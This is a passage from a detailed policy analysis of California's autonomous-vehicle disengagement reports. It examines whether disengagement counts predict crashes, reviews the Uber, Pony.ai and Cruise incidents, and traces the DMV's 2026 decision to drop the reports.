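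Accounts of who started these disengagements, and where, also conflict. Boggs and colleagues' summary lists human-initiated disengagements as the more likely kind, but Song and colleagues report that humans initiated only 25 percent of those sampled. The summary also describes disengagements by the car as more likely on streets and roads, while *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) reports the reverse. Boggs and colleagues' summary is the better authority on their own result, but their model estimated who started a disengagement once one had happened. They could not estimate how often cars disengaged per mile on a street, because the filings did not give miles by type of road.

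Ward's own analysis shows that the descriptions contained little independent information by 2023. That year's combined filings listed 6,584 disengagements but only 312 different descriptions. Each company generally used its own templates, so one sentence could account for hundreds of events. Ward used a program to sort the 312 descriptions into eight groups by topic, then named each group based on its most common words. One group contained 3,566 disengagements, and he attributed 1,926 of those to incorrect predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan.

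Software that groups descriptions by their wording tends to group them by company as well, since each company has its own phrases. It can also lose a description's meaning. One template ended with a note that the weather was "non-inclement" and the roads were dry. Ward's program removed "non-inclement" and kept "weather", so a report of good weather contributed the same word as a report of a storm. He named one of the eight groups for system failures in adverse conditions, but "weather" was among its common words, so some of those failures may well have happened in good weather.

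Ward also describes how other researchers tried to turn the filings up to 2022 into virtual driving tests. They found that the descriptions were very repetitive and often had too little detail to reconstruct what had happened. Such tests would have been one of the best uses of the descriptions, because a company could have run another company's difficult cases on its own software.

### Do disengagements predict crashes?

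In August 2024 the US Department of Transportation published an analysis of the disengagement filings as the first part of an effort to define the "crash problem" of self-driving cars. Researchers had been looking for a connection between disengagements and crashes since the first filings. In *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements*, Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) examined trends, average mileage before a failure and contributing factors, and criticized the regulation. According to Ward, they found that its wording and structure made the data less clear and less useful. They still described disengagements as "safety-critical failures".

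Their best-known figure is one crash for every 178 disengagements. Ward reports it as an average, while Song and colleagues report that one disengagement in 178 led to a crash. The claims differ because many crashes involve no disengagement. Banerjee and colleagues also mixed them up. They divided 5,328 disengagements by 42 crashes to get one crash per 127 disengagements, but also wrote that 42 of the disengagements had led to crashes. Song and colleagues credit the same study with finding that only 23 percent of the crashes involved a disengagement. That would be about ten of the 42 crashes, or one for every 550 disengagements.

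The claim that disengagements predict crashes could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. One is that both totals rise as cars drive more miles. Another is that companies with lower disengagement rates have fewer crashes per mile. The third is that the same situations cause both, so studying disengagements would help prevent crashes.

Total crashes and total disengagements both rise with miles driven. Dixit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between cumulative crashes and cumulative miles, but cumulative totals can never fall, so nearly any two of them will be strongly correlated. Monthly figures are a fairer test, and their correlation was 0.73 for all companies together and 0.49 for Google alone, which had nine of the ten crashes. Google's result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Banerjee and colleagues found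 that total disengagements rose steadily with total miles. A company that doubles its driving should expect more crashes and disengagements, whatever the quality of its cars.

For the rankings to measure safety, companies with lower disengagement rates had to crash less per mile. The table compares Hong and colleagues' disengagement figures with the crash figures that Song and colleagues compiled for 2015 to 2019. The last column gives the range of true crash rates compatible with each record at the 95 percent confidence level, assuming crashes happen at random at a steady rate.

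| Company | Disengagements per million miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 83 | 63 | 15 | 12 to 20 |
| Cruise | 120 | 95 | 67 | 54 to 82 |
| Pony.ai | 225 | 2 | 10 | 1 to 38 |
| Zoox | 593 | 4 | 40 | 11 to 102 |

The rank correlation between the two orders, which would be 1 if they were identical and −1 if they were opposite, is exactly zero. Cruise had the second-lowest disengagement rate and the highest crash rate. Four companies are too few to settle the matter, and the periods differ. Waymo and Cruise fit the claim, but they drove on such different streets that this proves little. Pony.ai and Cruise contradict it, and the gap between their crash rates is too large to attribute to chance.

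Apple is an extreme case. From April 2017 to November 2019, Apple drove 88,283 miles and reported 76,649 disengagements, a rate more than 10,000 times Waymo's. Song and colleagues list one crash for Apple over those miles, or 11 per million miles, slightly below Waymo's rate. One crash is far too few to show that Apple's cars were safer. But if crashes had risen in proportion to reported disengagements, Apple would have had more than 10,000 crashes.

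Banerjee and colleagues found far higher rates of both disengagements and crashes for Cruise than for Waymo. This seems to support the claim, but the comparison is partly circular. The DMV had removed identifying details from some crash reports, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for individual cars. Instead, they divided each company's median disengagement rate by its number of disengagements per crash, so a high disengagement rate produces a high crash rate.

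For Cruise, this method gives one crash about every 113 miles, while dividing its 10,015 miles by its 14 crashes gives one every 715. Banerjee and colleagues based their most striking result, that self-driving cars crashed up to 4,000 times as often as human drivers, on the 113-mile figure. Using the 715-mile figure would reduce the ratio to about 700. Even this ratio is too high, because their figure for human drivers covered only highways and freeways, while companies had to report any crash on any road.

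**The typical crash and the typical disengagement look like different events.** The best evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who read the reports of 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 and wrote out each one as a sequence of events. In all of them, the car had been driving itself just before the collision or the disengagement. Another road user ran into the test car in 92 percent of the crashes, and the test car had stopped first in 40 percent. Disengagement filings, by contrast, mostly describe something the test car got wrong.

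Only 41 of the 168 crashes, or 24 percent, included a disengagement. Song and colleagues matched them to the filings where they could and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of the disengagement | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Test driver's precaution | 19 |
| Reckless road user | 16 |
| Unwanted movement by the car | 3 |
| Planned as part of a test | 2 |
| Test driver's error | 1 |

They attributed none of the 41 to the car's perception, hardware or software, but they counted reckless road users as a separate category, which affects that result. Banerjee and colleagues describe a crash in which a Waymo car decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a car changing lanes behind hit the Waymo car. In its log, Waymo blamed either a reckless road user or an incorrect prediction of behavior. Banerjee and colleagues blamed the car's perception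 system for not keeping up with the situation. If they were right, the same situation caused both the disengagement and the crash, and readers could easily miss that in a table of causes.

Song and colleagues also calculated that a collision came immediately after the disengagement 68 percent of the time. Their sample included only crashes, leaving out the thousands of disengagements that ended safely, so the figure does not mean that 68 percent of disengagements end in a crash.

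Some disengagements in the crash reports were missing from the disengagement filings. When a collision followed a takeover, a company would have a much weaker argument that the takeover was only a precaution and not required for safety. The omissions also make any attempt to link the two sets of reports less reliable.

The connection is also hard to measure because the same fault can raise the disengagement count or the crash count, depending on whether the test driver takes over in time. In Google's replays, 13 of its 69 reported driver takeovers appeared to have prevented a contact, which is still the closest thing to direct evidence for the third claim.

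Khattak, Fontaine and Smith, in *Exploratory investigation of disengagements and crashes in autonomous vehicles under mixed traffic*, used an endogenous switching model, which allows for hidden factors, such as a driver's alertness, that could affect both whether a disengagement happens and whether a crash does. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), they identified factors that could make a disengagement without a crash more likely. Identifying such factors is more useful than checking whether yearly totals of disengagements and crashes move together.

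Even with a good model, researchers cannot know what the cars would have done if nobody had intervened. Song and colleagues warned that their crash rates therefore did not reflect the true safety of the driving systems. Measuring that safety would require complete information from tests without human intervention.

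## 2018 to 2023: driverless permits, serious crashes and what the count missed

In April 2018, California began to allow tests with nobody in the driver's seat. The DMV kept disengagements as its measure and added a clause for driverless cars, under which a deactivation counted if it was required for safety.

The clause doesn't specify who decides what safety requires. A test driver is in the car and can see the road, but in a driverless car the decision would usually fall to a remote operator. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) describes a remote operator as a person outside the driver's seat who can either drive the car or bring it to a "minimal risk condition", roughly a safe stop. The DMV had planned to put remote operators through the same training program as test drivers, but after public comments it asked only for sufficient training.

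The same revision also removed some useful information. The draft rules had required companies to state whether each disengagement was "safety related or a planned test." The DMV deleted this requirement, along with the requirement to describe the prevented incident, which Apple had opposed. Labeling planned tests would have helped readers set aside Bosch's deliberate search for edge cases, although each company would still have classified its own disengagements.

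### A mistake with nobody to correct it

A count of disengagements contains information about a car's mistakes because a test driver catches many of them before they do any harm. Without a driver, the same mistakes have different endings:

| What happens | With a test driver | With nobody in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects a fault and shuts down | The driver takes the wheel: one disengagement | One disengagement, with nobody in the seat to steer |
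| The car misjudges a pedestrian and doesn't notice | The driver brakes: one disengagement | No disengagement before the collision |
| The car stops in traffic and can't work out how to go on | The driver steers around the obstacle: often not reported | The car blocks the lane until it moves off or somebody fetches it: one disengagement at most |

Suppose a company's software makes ten mistakes in 50,000 miles. If a test driver catches all ten and the company reports them, it scores 5,000 miles per disengagement. Without the driver, other road users might get out of the way seven times, the car might get stuck twice, and it might hit somebody once. The company could then truthfully report no disengagements, so its record would look perfect even though its cars had become more dangerous.

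Remote operators only partly solve this problem. The 2018 rules required a test driver or a remote operator to supervise a test car continuously, but a person watching over a data link is much less likely than a driver in the car to stop it in the second or two before it reaches a pedestrian. An operator who only tells a waiting car that it may drive around a parked truck has not deactivated autonomous mode, so the help doesn't count as a disengagement.

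### Deployment takes the busiest cars out of the data

Because the reports excluded driving under a deployment permit, reported miles could fall while the cars drove more. The reported total fell from 9.1 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) says the likely reason was that Waymo had moved more of its driving from testing to deployment. Cruise also lost its permits for driverless cars in late 2023, which probably explains part of the fall. Meanwhile, passenger trips in autonomous vehicles in San Francisco rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024.

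The move to deployment also distorts a company's score. A company might drive a million miles with finished software, at 20,000 miles per disengagement, and another million with an experimental version, at 2,000. It would report 550 disengagements and score about 3,600 miles per disengagement. If it carried paying passengers with the finished software the next year, under a deployment permit, and changed nothing else, its score would drop to 2,000 because its report would include only the experimental miles. A reader would think the company had got worse.

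Regulators still received some data on deployed cars. According to the California State Assembly, companies kept sending the DMV crash reports for these cars, although the DMV's rules did not require it. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, collected records of trips, collisions and complaints. But companies asked it to keep much of this confidential, and SFCTA found that the commission had listed some of those requests as "under review" for more than three years. SFCTA had a stake in this complaint because it wanted local governments to have more say over the cars, but it also had to use synthetic data to demonstrate its own proposal because the real data were inadequate.

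### Uber in Tempe: a bad number and a fatal crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, two weeks before California's driverless rules took effect, a self-driving Uber with a test driver aboard hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Arizona did not require disengagement reports, so the public learned about Uber's intervention rate there only through leaks.

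Morris (2017) described leaked internal documents showing that in one week of March 2017, Uber's drivers took over every 0.8 miles, or about every 200 miles counting only critical interventions. A year later, Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, while Waymo had averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California.

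Waymo's figure is about 430 times better than Uber's, but the two don't measure the same thing. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* notes that Uber's came from internal documents and Waymo's from its filing with California, which left out most takeovers. With the rough estimate of 127 miles between all of Waymo's takeovers in 2016, the gap shrinks to about tenfold. In BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith warned against drawing conclusions from one week of Uber's figures, which suggested that its drivers often intervened out of caution.

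Still, people inside the company thought the cars were doing badly. Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, emailed Uber's executives five days before the crash. According to Smart Cities Dive, he wrote that drivers had to take control every one to three miles and that the cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles." The second claim is hard to reconcile with Uber's records, which list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the previous 18 months. The Uber car struck something in only two of them. Miller may have counted incidents that the records left out, since he also complained that Uber had not promptly investigated some incidents.

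The Tempe crash is therefore a poor example of a dangerous car with a good score. An official who had seen Uber's figures would have had good reason to ask questions, but would not have learned from them what was about to go wrong. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, criticized Arizona's regulators for doing little despite the warning signs.

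The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates serious accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The car's radar detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the software switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it changed its mind it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she was crossing.
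- **1.2 seconds:** The software recognized an emergency. Uber had designed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, because it worried about false alarms.
- **0.2 seconds:** The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.
- **0.02 seconds:** The test driver took the steering wheel, which switched off the automated driving system. The car was going 39 mph and was about a foot from Herzberg.

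Under California's definition, that last movement of the wheel would have been a disengagement. Another had occurred about 19 minutes earlier, when the system warned that it was disengaging. The driver took control three seconds later and gave it back ten seconds after that. If a fault caused the earlier one, each disengagement would have taken up one row on California's form. Uber at least had drivers label a takeover on a tablet as "Critical" or "Autonomy", depending on whether the situation had been hazardous.

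The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A driver who isn't watching the road also takes over less often, so inattention improves a company's miles per disengagement until there is a serious crash. Uber had recently cut its crews from two people to one and rarely checked the video from the cameras facing its drivers.

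### Was Uber trying to reduce interventions?

In its November 2018 safety report, Uber acknowledged that some of the ways it had tracked progress created "perverse incentives", according to Business Insider, which explained that employees might feel pressure not to take control even when they should. The blog post *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan* also interpreted Uber as agreeing that pure disengagement counts can reward the wrong things.

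The NTSB found that, in designing for emergencies, Uber expected drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the system had made an error or misclassified an object. This is hard to reconcile with Uber's other instructions, which told drivers to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake so they could take over fast. In Tempe, the misclassification came more than four seconds before the emergency, and a takeover would have been most useful during those seconds.

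Uber's self-driving team was also under pressure to make the ride smoother. Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal emails. In November 2017, a product manager asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a big demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard by itself. They gave safety as the reason in their email, since sudden moves can surprise other drivers, and Uber gave the NTSB a similar explanation. The employees suspected that managers also wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive, which the timing makes plausible but doesn't prove.

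The driver in Tempe was looking at her phone, and none of this shows that she held back from intervening to protect a statistic. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a company can reduce the number of unpleasant or embarrassing events by making its car react less, which leaves more for the human to catch.

Miller later described miles per disengagement as "not meaningful in terms of safety", in a study reported by The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019). He had used the rate of takeovers in his own warning a year earlier, but the two positions are compatible. Takeovers every mile or two are a sign of trouble, especially to a manager who knows the roads and the crews, but a high published score from a company that chooses which takeovers to include is much weaker evidence that its cars are safe.

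The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and have a group of experts review each plan before granting permission. It did not recommend that the state collect disengagement counts.

### Pony.ai: the disengagement that caused a crash

Pony.ai, a Chinese-American company backed by Toyota, averaged 6,476 miles per disengagement in the year to November 2019, one of the better scores in California. On October 28, 2021, one of its driverless cars hit a street sign on a median in Fremont, injuring no one.

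Pony.ai explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety. The software regularly checked whether its estimate of the car's location was correct. On this drive, a tiny error from rounding a long decimal caused the check to report a mismatch when there was none, which shut down the automated driving system while the car was moving. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into the sign.

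Here the disengagement came first and caused the crash. With a test driver in the seat, the disengagement would probably have been harmless. Drivers in the early California filings took about 0.85 seconds on average to respond to a warning, so a test driver would have had up to a second and a half left to steer. A fault that causes a collision in driverless testing could therefore appear as one unremarkable row in a report from testing with a driver. Walker Smith had raised this problem about Waymo's 2016 figures.

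The yearly score also could not have revealed this fault. Pony.ai began releasing the software with the faulty code in July 2021, and the latest annual report the DMV had published before the crash covered driving only up to November 2020. Pony.ai corrected the code on the evening of the crash and updated all three affected systems the next day, before the next annual report was published.

California suspended Pony.ai's driverless permit in December because of the crash, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. NHTSA also opened an inquiry into whether the company had reported the crash on time and accurately. According to Audacy's *Bay Area self-driving car company crash report under federal investigation*, the agency alleged that it had not heard from the company until November 12, fifteen days after the crash. Pony.ai said it had made a good-faith effort to comply.

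### Blocked streets in San Francisco

By 2022, Cruise and Waymo could both run cars without drivers throughout San Francisco, and residents began calling 911 about cars that had stopped in the road. SFCTA wrote to the Public Utilities Commission in January 2023, urging it to turn down Waymo's application for citywide commercial service. Its letter, which the California State Assembly quotes, describes unplanned stops lasting from a few minutes to hours. The stops were concentrated downtown, at intersections, on bus and bicycle routes, and on the 12 percent of streets that had more than 68 percent of the city's severe and fatal crashes.

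SFCTA thought the calls represented only a fraction of the stops, because most of the reported ones happened late at night and few people would think to call 911 about a stopped driverless car. It had no official count to compare them with. The DMV learned of the stops through social media and the news, and did not require companies to report them until 2026. The cars were not to blame for every stop, since activists deliberately stopped some in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

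A driverless car that stops in front of an ambulance can do serious harm without a collision, because there is no longer anyone inside to drive it out of the way. But it may stay in autonomous mode the whole time, waiting for instructions or a gap in the traffic. Even if an employee eventually comes to drive it away, the company can argue that this wasn't a disengagement, as it can when a car stops at roadworks.

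The count could also miss hard braking, because a car that brakes too hard and then drives on stays in autonomous mode. NHTSA began investigating Cruise in 2023 after complaints that its cars braked inappropriately and that other vehicles had hit them from behind. It closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise issued a software recall.

City officials had limited influence over driverless testing. An earlier draft of the 2018 rules required companies to coordinate driverless tests with local authorities, but the DMV reduced this to giving them written notice of where and when the cars would run.

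### Cruise, October 2, 2023

In August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise to offer paid rides across the city at all hours. Within days, Cruise cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit, but it instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

Cruise came second in the disengagement rankings for 2020, with 28,520 miles per disengagement. That year it became the first company with a permit to test without drivers in parts of San Francisco, although the permit did not depend on its score.

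On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet. According to SFCTA, she was pinned until emergency responders arrived.

The first impact might have happened to any car, and the driver who fled was most responsible for it. But the Cruise car's software then made it move again. A test driver who had just felt the car hit someone would almost certainly have kept it still, and the company would have had to report a takeover. With nobody on board, the harm could be done before any disengagement. Few test drives would have revealed the problem in advance, because it could appear only after a car had hit someone. A score based on thousands of miles of ordinary driving therefore contains almost no information about how a car behaves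 when a person is underneath it.

The DMV then took away Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. According to the Assembly's account, Cruise allegedly paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

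### What three failures can prove

This section covers Uber, Pony.ai and Cruise because something went wrong at each, so their cases can't show how well the score predicted crashes in general. If 20 companies had good scores and 20 had bad ones, and one of the first group and ten of the second had a serious crash, the score would be a valuable warning. But an account of only the one company with a good score that crashed could make it look worthless. Testing the score also requires data on companies that didn't crash. The available crash statistics include some of them but don't settle the question.

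Cruise disproves the claim that a company with a good score is safe from serious failure, and Pony.ai is a milder counterexample. Both companies' scores came from cars with test drivers, running software one to three years older than the software in use when the failures happened. That is a good reason not to use such a score to decide whether a car can go without a driver. The Robot Report had done roughly that with Waymo's score in 2018.

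The dispute over Cruise's video is relevant to the disengagement reports because they also depended on each company's candor. The DMV could watch a video and ask what happened next, but an annual report with a few rows and a mileage total would have given it much less to ask about.

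## 2024 to April 2026: the regulator drops the disengagement count

In February 2024, less than five months after a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Assembly Member Matt Haney introduced a bill to extend the disengagement reports to deployed cars. In the bill's April text (LegiScan, *Assembly Bill No. 3061*, 2024), legislators complained that the DMV collected no data once a company moved from testing to deployment. This was a slight exaggeration, because the DMV stopped collecting disengagement data at that point but still received crash reports.

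Under AB 3061, companies would have had to report every collision, traffic violation and disengagement in California from July 31, 2025, whether they were testing or carrying paying passengers. The DMV would have had to publish the reports within 30 days. Members of the public with direct evidence of an incident could also have sent in reports, which the DMV could have used to check the companies' accounts. An earlier version set fines of at least $26,315 a day for violations, including false reports, but the April version let the DMV decide whether to impose a fine.

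Haney took his definition of a disengagement almost word for word from section 227.50, including its ambiguities. For deployed cars, a count based on that definition would have missed many incidents. For example, if a robotaxi stopped in a bus lane, waited 12 minutes for instructions and then drove on, it would never have left autonomous mode, so there would be no disengagement to report.

The April version dealt with this case separately. It required quarterly reports of "unplanned stops", meaning stops of at least 90 seconds in a roadway where traffic should be moving, except to pick up or drop off a passenger. The company would have had to report that the car stopped for 720 seconds and blocked a bus lane, and how the stop ended. Two people with the same recording may well disagree on whether safety required a takeover, but they will nearly always agree on whether a stop lasted 90 seconds.

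The April version would also have required companies to break down their mileage by municipality and by whether a safety driver was in control, only supervising or absent. Readers could then have compared one company's San Francisco miles with another's, but they still could not have separated freeway miles from those on city streets.

Legislators changed the requirements several times. LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* summarizes another version, which required reports at least once a year, covering only collisions and disengagements. The final bill added quarterly totals of miles, immobilizations and traffic citations, and gave the DMV 90 days to publish. According to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), the Senate passed it 31 to 7 on August 27, and the Assembly agreed 65 to 4 the next day.

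Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 27. In his message, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), he supported the bill's intent but called its timeline "infeasible" for the DMV, and said the DMV had just released draft regulations to address many of the same concerns. Both votes had exceeded the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but the Legislature did not override this one. The draft regulations still included disengagement reports, which the DMV removed about 14 months later.

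### From a yearly count to evidence for a permit

The DMV released that draft in August 2024 for informal comments, before the legal rulemaking began. It would have required companies to report their disengagements and miles every month instead of every year. In SFMTA (2024), the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, which runs the city's transit and manages its streets, welcomed the monthly reports and the new reporting requirements for deployed cars. SFCTA (2024) made data reporting and transparency one of four main subjects in its comments.

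Monthly reports would have fixed one weakness of the annual reports, which were often out of date. If the faulty code behind Pony.ai's crash in October 2021 had already been shutting down cars with test drivers on board, a monthly report might have alerted the DMV in August or September.

The DMV began the formal process on April 25, 2025. According to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load if New DMV Law*, the proposal kept monthly disengagement reports and added reports of immobilizations, hard braking and system failures. It also added disengagement data to applications for deployment and for testing without a driver. To test without a driver, a company would have had to submit its disengagements from the past year, their causes and what it had done to remedy them.

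Under the old rules, companies didn't have to include disengagements in either application. The DMV proposed using the counts in its own permit decisions six years after it began warning the public not to compare companies by them. The proposal only partly conflicted with that warning, because the DMV wanted the count as evidence about one applicant and didn't say how many disengagements would be too many.

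The DMV did set minimum numbers of test miles. Makers of heavy vehicles, for example, could count some miles from other states but had to drive at least 100,000 in California. In the *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, the DMV explained that these minimums ensured "a sufficient evidence base" before it allowed driverless operation or deployment. Completing the miles didn't entitle a company to a permit, because officials still had to judge what had happened during the testing.

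The DMV also rejected a numerical limit on accidents. Two members of the public suggested a "strike system", in which a company with more than three accidents would have to attend a public hearing and could lose its permit. The DMV replied that this would set a rigid threshold based on event counts, and that it preferred to evaluate the whole system and act whenever the cars posed an unreasonable risk.

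An invented pair of applications shows why causes and remedies could be more useful than a score. Each company has driven 50,000 test miles:

- The first reports 25 disengagements, or one every 2,000 miles. Fifteen of them happened in the first 20,000 miles because the software misread traffic lights. The company repaired the fault and had no more disengagements of that kind in the remaining 30,000 miles.
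- The second reports three disengagements, or one every 16,667 miles. It describes each as a "perception discrepancy" and lists no repairs.

If the first company's repair had done nothing, its cars would have had about 22 more traffic-light disengagements in those 30,000 miles, so their absence is good evidence that the repair worked. An official would have reason to ask the second company many more questions, even though a newspaper would rank it far higher.

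The proposed forms would also have required applicants to state the version of their driving software. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that this would let the agency track risks by version. Officials could then have asked how many of the past year's disengagements came from the version that the company wanted to run without a driver. The scores of Cruise and Pony.ai came from older software than the versions that failed, and newspaper readers had no way to ask which version the scores reflected.

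However, the proposal had a serious drawback because it would give the count more weight without settling which takeovers belonged in it. A company has a stronger reason to keep its count low when it expects officials to read the count before deciding on a permit than when it is worried about a headline. The lack of a passing rate wouldn't remove this incentive, because a company that doesn't know what number would alarm the DMV will want the lowest number it can defend.

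### Who commented, and when

The DMV received 80 written comments between April 25 and June 9, 2025. About a third came from private individuals, most of whom simply opposed the regulations. Waymo, Zoox, Nuro, Tesla, Aurora, many other companies and their trade associations also wrote. The DMV held a public hearing in San Francisco on June 10, and 28 of the 30 speakers represented companies or business groups. The other two spoke for a county transportation authority and a taxi workers' association.

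According to the DMV, the industry collectively opposed expanding disengagement reporting and argued that other measures were more directly connected with safety. If the opposition was really collective, it included companies with very good scores, so embarrassment over poor scores can't fully explain it. Dropping the count would save every company the work of reporting, and the objections that Waymo, Cruise and Aurora had raised in 2020 were still sound.

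The San Francisco agencies wanted more data and stronger enforcement. SFMTA (2025), commenting in June with the city's police and fire departments, supported many of the provisions, including those clarifying the DMV's authority to use its enforcement tools. SFCTA (2025) commended the DMV for its leadership but had reservations. A city can want monthly mileage and disengagement figures to learn where companies are testing and when something has changed, so the agencies' support for more reporting does not mean that they considered disengagements a good safety score.

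Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety and the Consumer Attorneys of California also filed comments. Consumer Watchdog, which had publicized the disengagement reports since 2016, is on neither the DMV's list of written comments from this period nor its list of speakers at the hearing. Supporters of the count had little reason to defend it at the time, since the proposal would have expanded it.

On December 3, the California DMV announced that it had dropped disengagement reports from its proposed rules (*DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles*, 2025). The earlier proposal, which had a 45-day comment period, had kept the reports. The public had 15 days to comment on the revision. Companies would instead file system failure reports, which cover cases where a test driver takes over after a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably.

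Trucking Dive, a trade news site, quoted Earl Adams Jr., a former federal trucking regulator, who took the short comment period as a strong sign that the DMV was ready to finish. He was not neutral, having spoken for Plus AI, a self-driving truck company, at the June hearing, but he was right. The SFMTA, again joined by the police and fire departments, sent comments on December 18, the last day, and praised the DMV's national leadership (SFMTA, 2025). The DMV took comments on a second revision from January 21 to February 5, 2026, and adopted the rules on April 28 without bringing back disengagement reports.

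### The DMV's reasons

In its final statement, the DMV said it dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights." It also gave a weaker version of this reason, saying that it "no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful metric" of how safely a system performs. The weaker version doesn't by itself justify abolishing the reports, because a measure can be useful without being the most meaningful one.

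The DMV based its decision largely on an argument from the industry, which goes roughly like this:

1. Disengagements, immobilizations and system failures all record similar situations, in which the automated driving system stops driving.
2. Test drivers often disengage the system for routine reasons or at their own discretion, when nothing has failed.
3. Of the three measures, disengagements therefore have the least direct connection with safety.
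4. The DMV can collect the other two and drop disengagements without losing much.

The first step works when a car detects a fault and hands over to its driver. It works less well when the car fails to detect a pedestrian, because the system keeps driving until the test driver brakes. Google's simulations suggested that 13 of the driver takeovers in its first report had prevented a contact. A regulator has more reason to want reports of such takeovers than of almost anything else in a test.

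The second step is true of takeovers in general, but whether it was true of reported disengagements depended on the company. Apple at first reported nearly everything, and Cruise reported very little. The argument shows that the DMV needed to separate routine takeovers from dangerous ones, which the definition of a disengagement was supposed to do.

The DMV also wanted to reduce paperwork. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) says the change would avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations." When a member of the public complained that the regulations were too burdensome, the DMV listed removing disengagement reports among its efficiency improvements. Reducing paperwork is a legitimate aim, but it doesn't show whether the reports were informative.

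When the DMV explained the repeal, it did not mention the rankings, which were the best-known misuse of the reports. It did worry that its new reports of hard braking could mislead the public, and it raised the threshold for those partly to avoid recording harmless maneuvers. The DMV also did not cite any analysis of the disengagement filings, although it had a little over eleven years of them and researchers had studied them since 2016. It could have made a stronger case by citing that research, which had found no reliable connection between companies' disengagement rates and their crash rates.

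### "Any deactivation"

The DMV's main reason also depends on an inaccurate description of its old rule. In the final statement, it wrote that section 227.50 had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions." But the definition in the California Code of Regulations covers only detected failures and takeovers required for safety.

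The word "precautionary" is easier to defend than "routine". Some precautionary takeovers counted as disengagements if reasonable doubt about the car was enough to make a takeover necessary for safety. But no reasonable reading of the DMV's definition includes routine takeovers, which the agency had meant to exclude.

The DMV's description is wrong about what the law required. The DMV may have been describing what companies filed. The Toyota Research Institute reported almost 3,000 disengagements for 2019 and called nearly all of them proactive, and Apple reported tens of thousands for 2018, including many that the rule didn't cover. The DMV may also have borrowed the description from commenters who wanted to end the reports. The statement doesn't include the basis for the description.

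The mistake matters because it implies that the DMV had to change the rule to get rid of routine deactivations. The rule already excluded them, so the DMV could have told companies to stop reporting them and published examples of what to include. It could also have audited a sample of takeovers to check whether companies were applying the definition consistently.

An audit would also have revealed underreporting, which the DMV's explanation leaves out. Companies could omit a takeover by deciding afterward that safety had not required it. By the one rough estimate available, Cruise had once reported only about 4 percent of its safety-related takeovers. For a regulator, missing dangerous takeovers is worse than including harmless ones, because officials can skip a harmless entry but can't ask about a takeover that was never reported.

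There were still good reasons to drop the disengagement count, better than the one the DMV gave. Even if the DMV had enforced its definition perfectly, companies would still have driven on different roads and tested for different purposes, and their busiest cars would have been exempt.

### The last annual reports

The California DMV announced the last of the annual disengagement reports on February 20, 2026, about two months before it adopted the new rules. Companies had driven more than nine million test miles between December 1, 2024, and November 30, 2025. The DMV also listed the measures it expected to use in place of the disengagement count.

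Consumer Watchdog compared the companies anyway. The table below shows its figures for three of them. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for each company's true average.

| Company | Autonomous test miles | Reported disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
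| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

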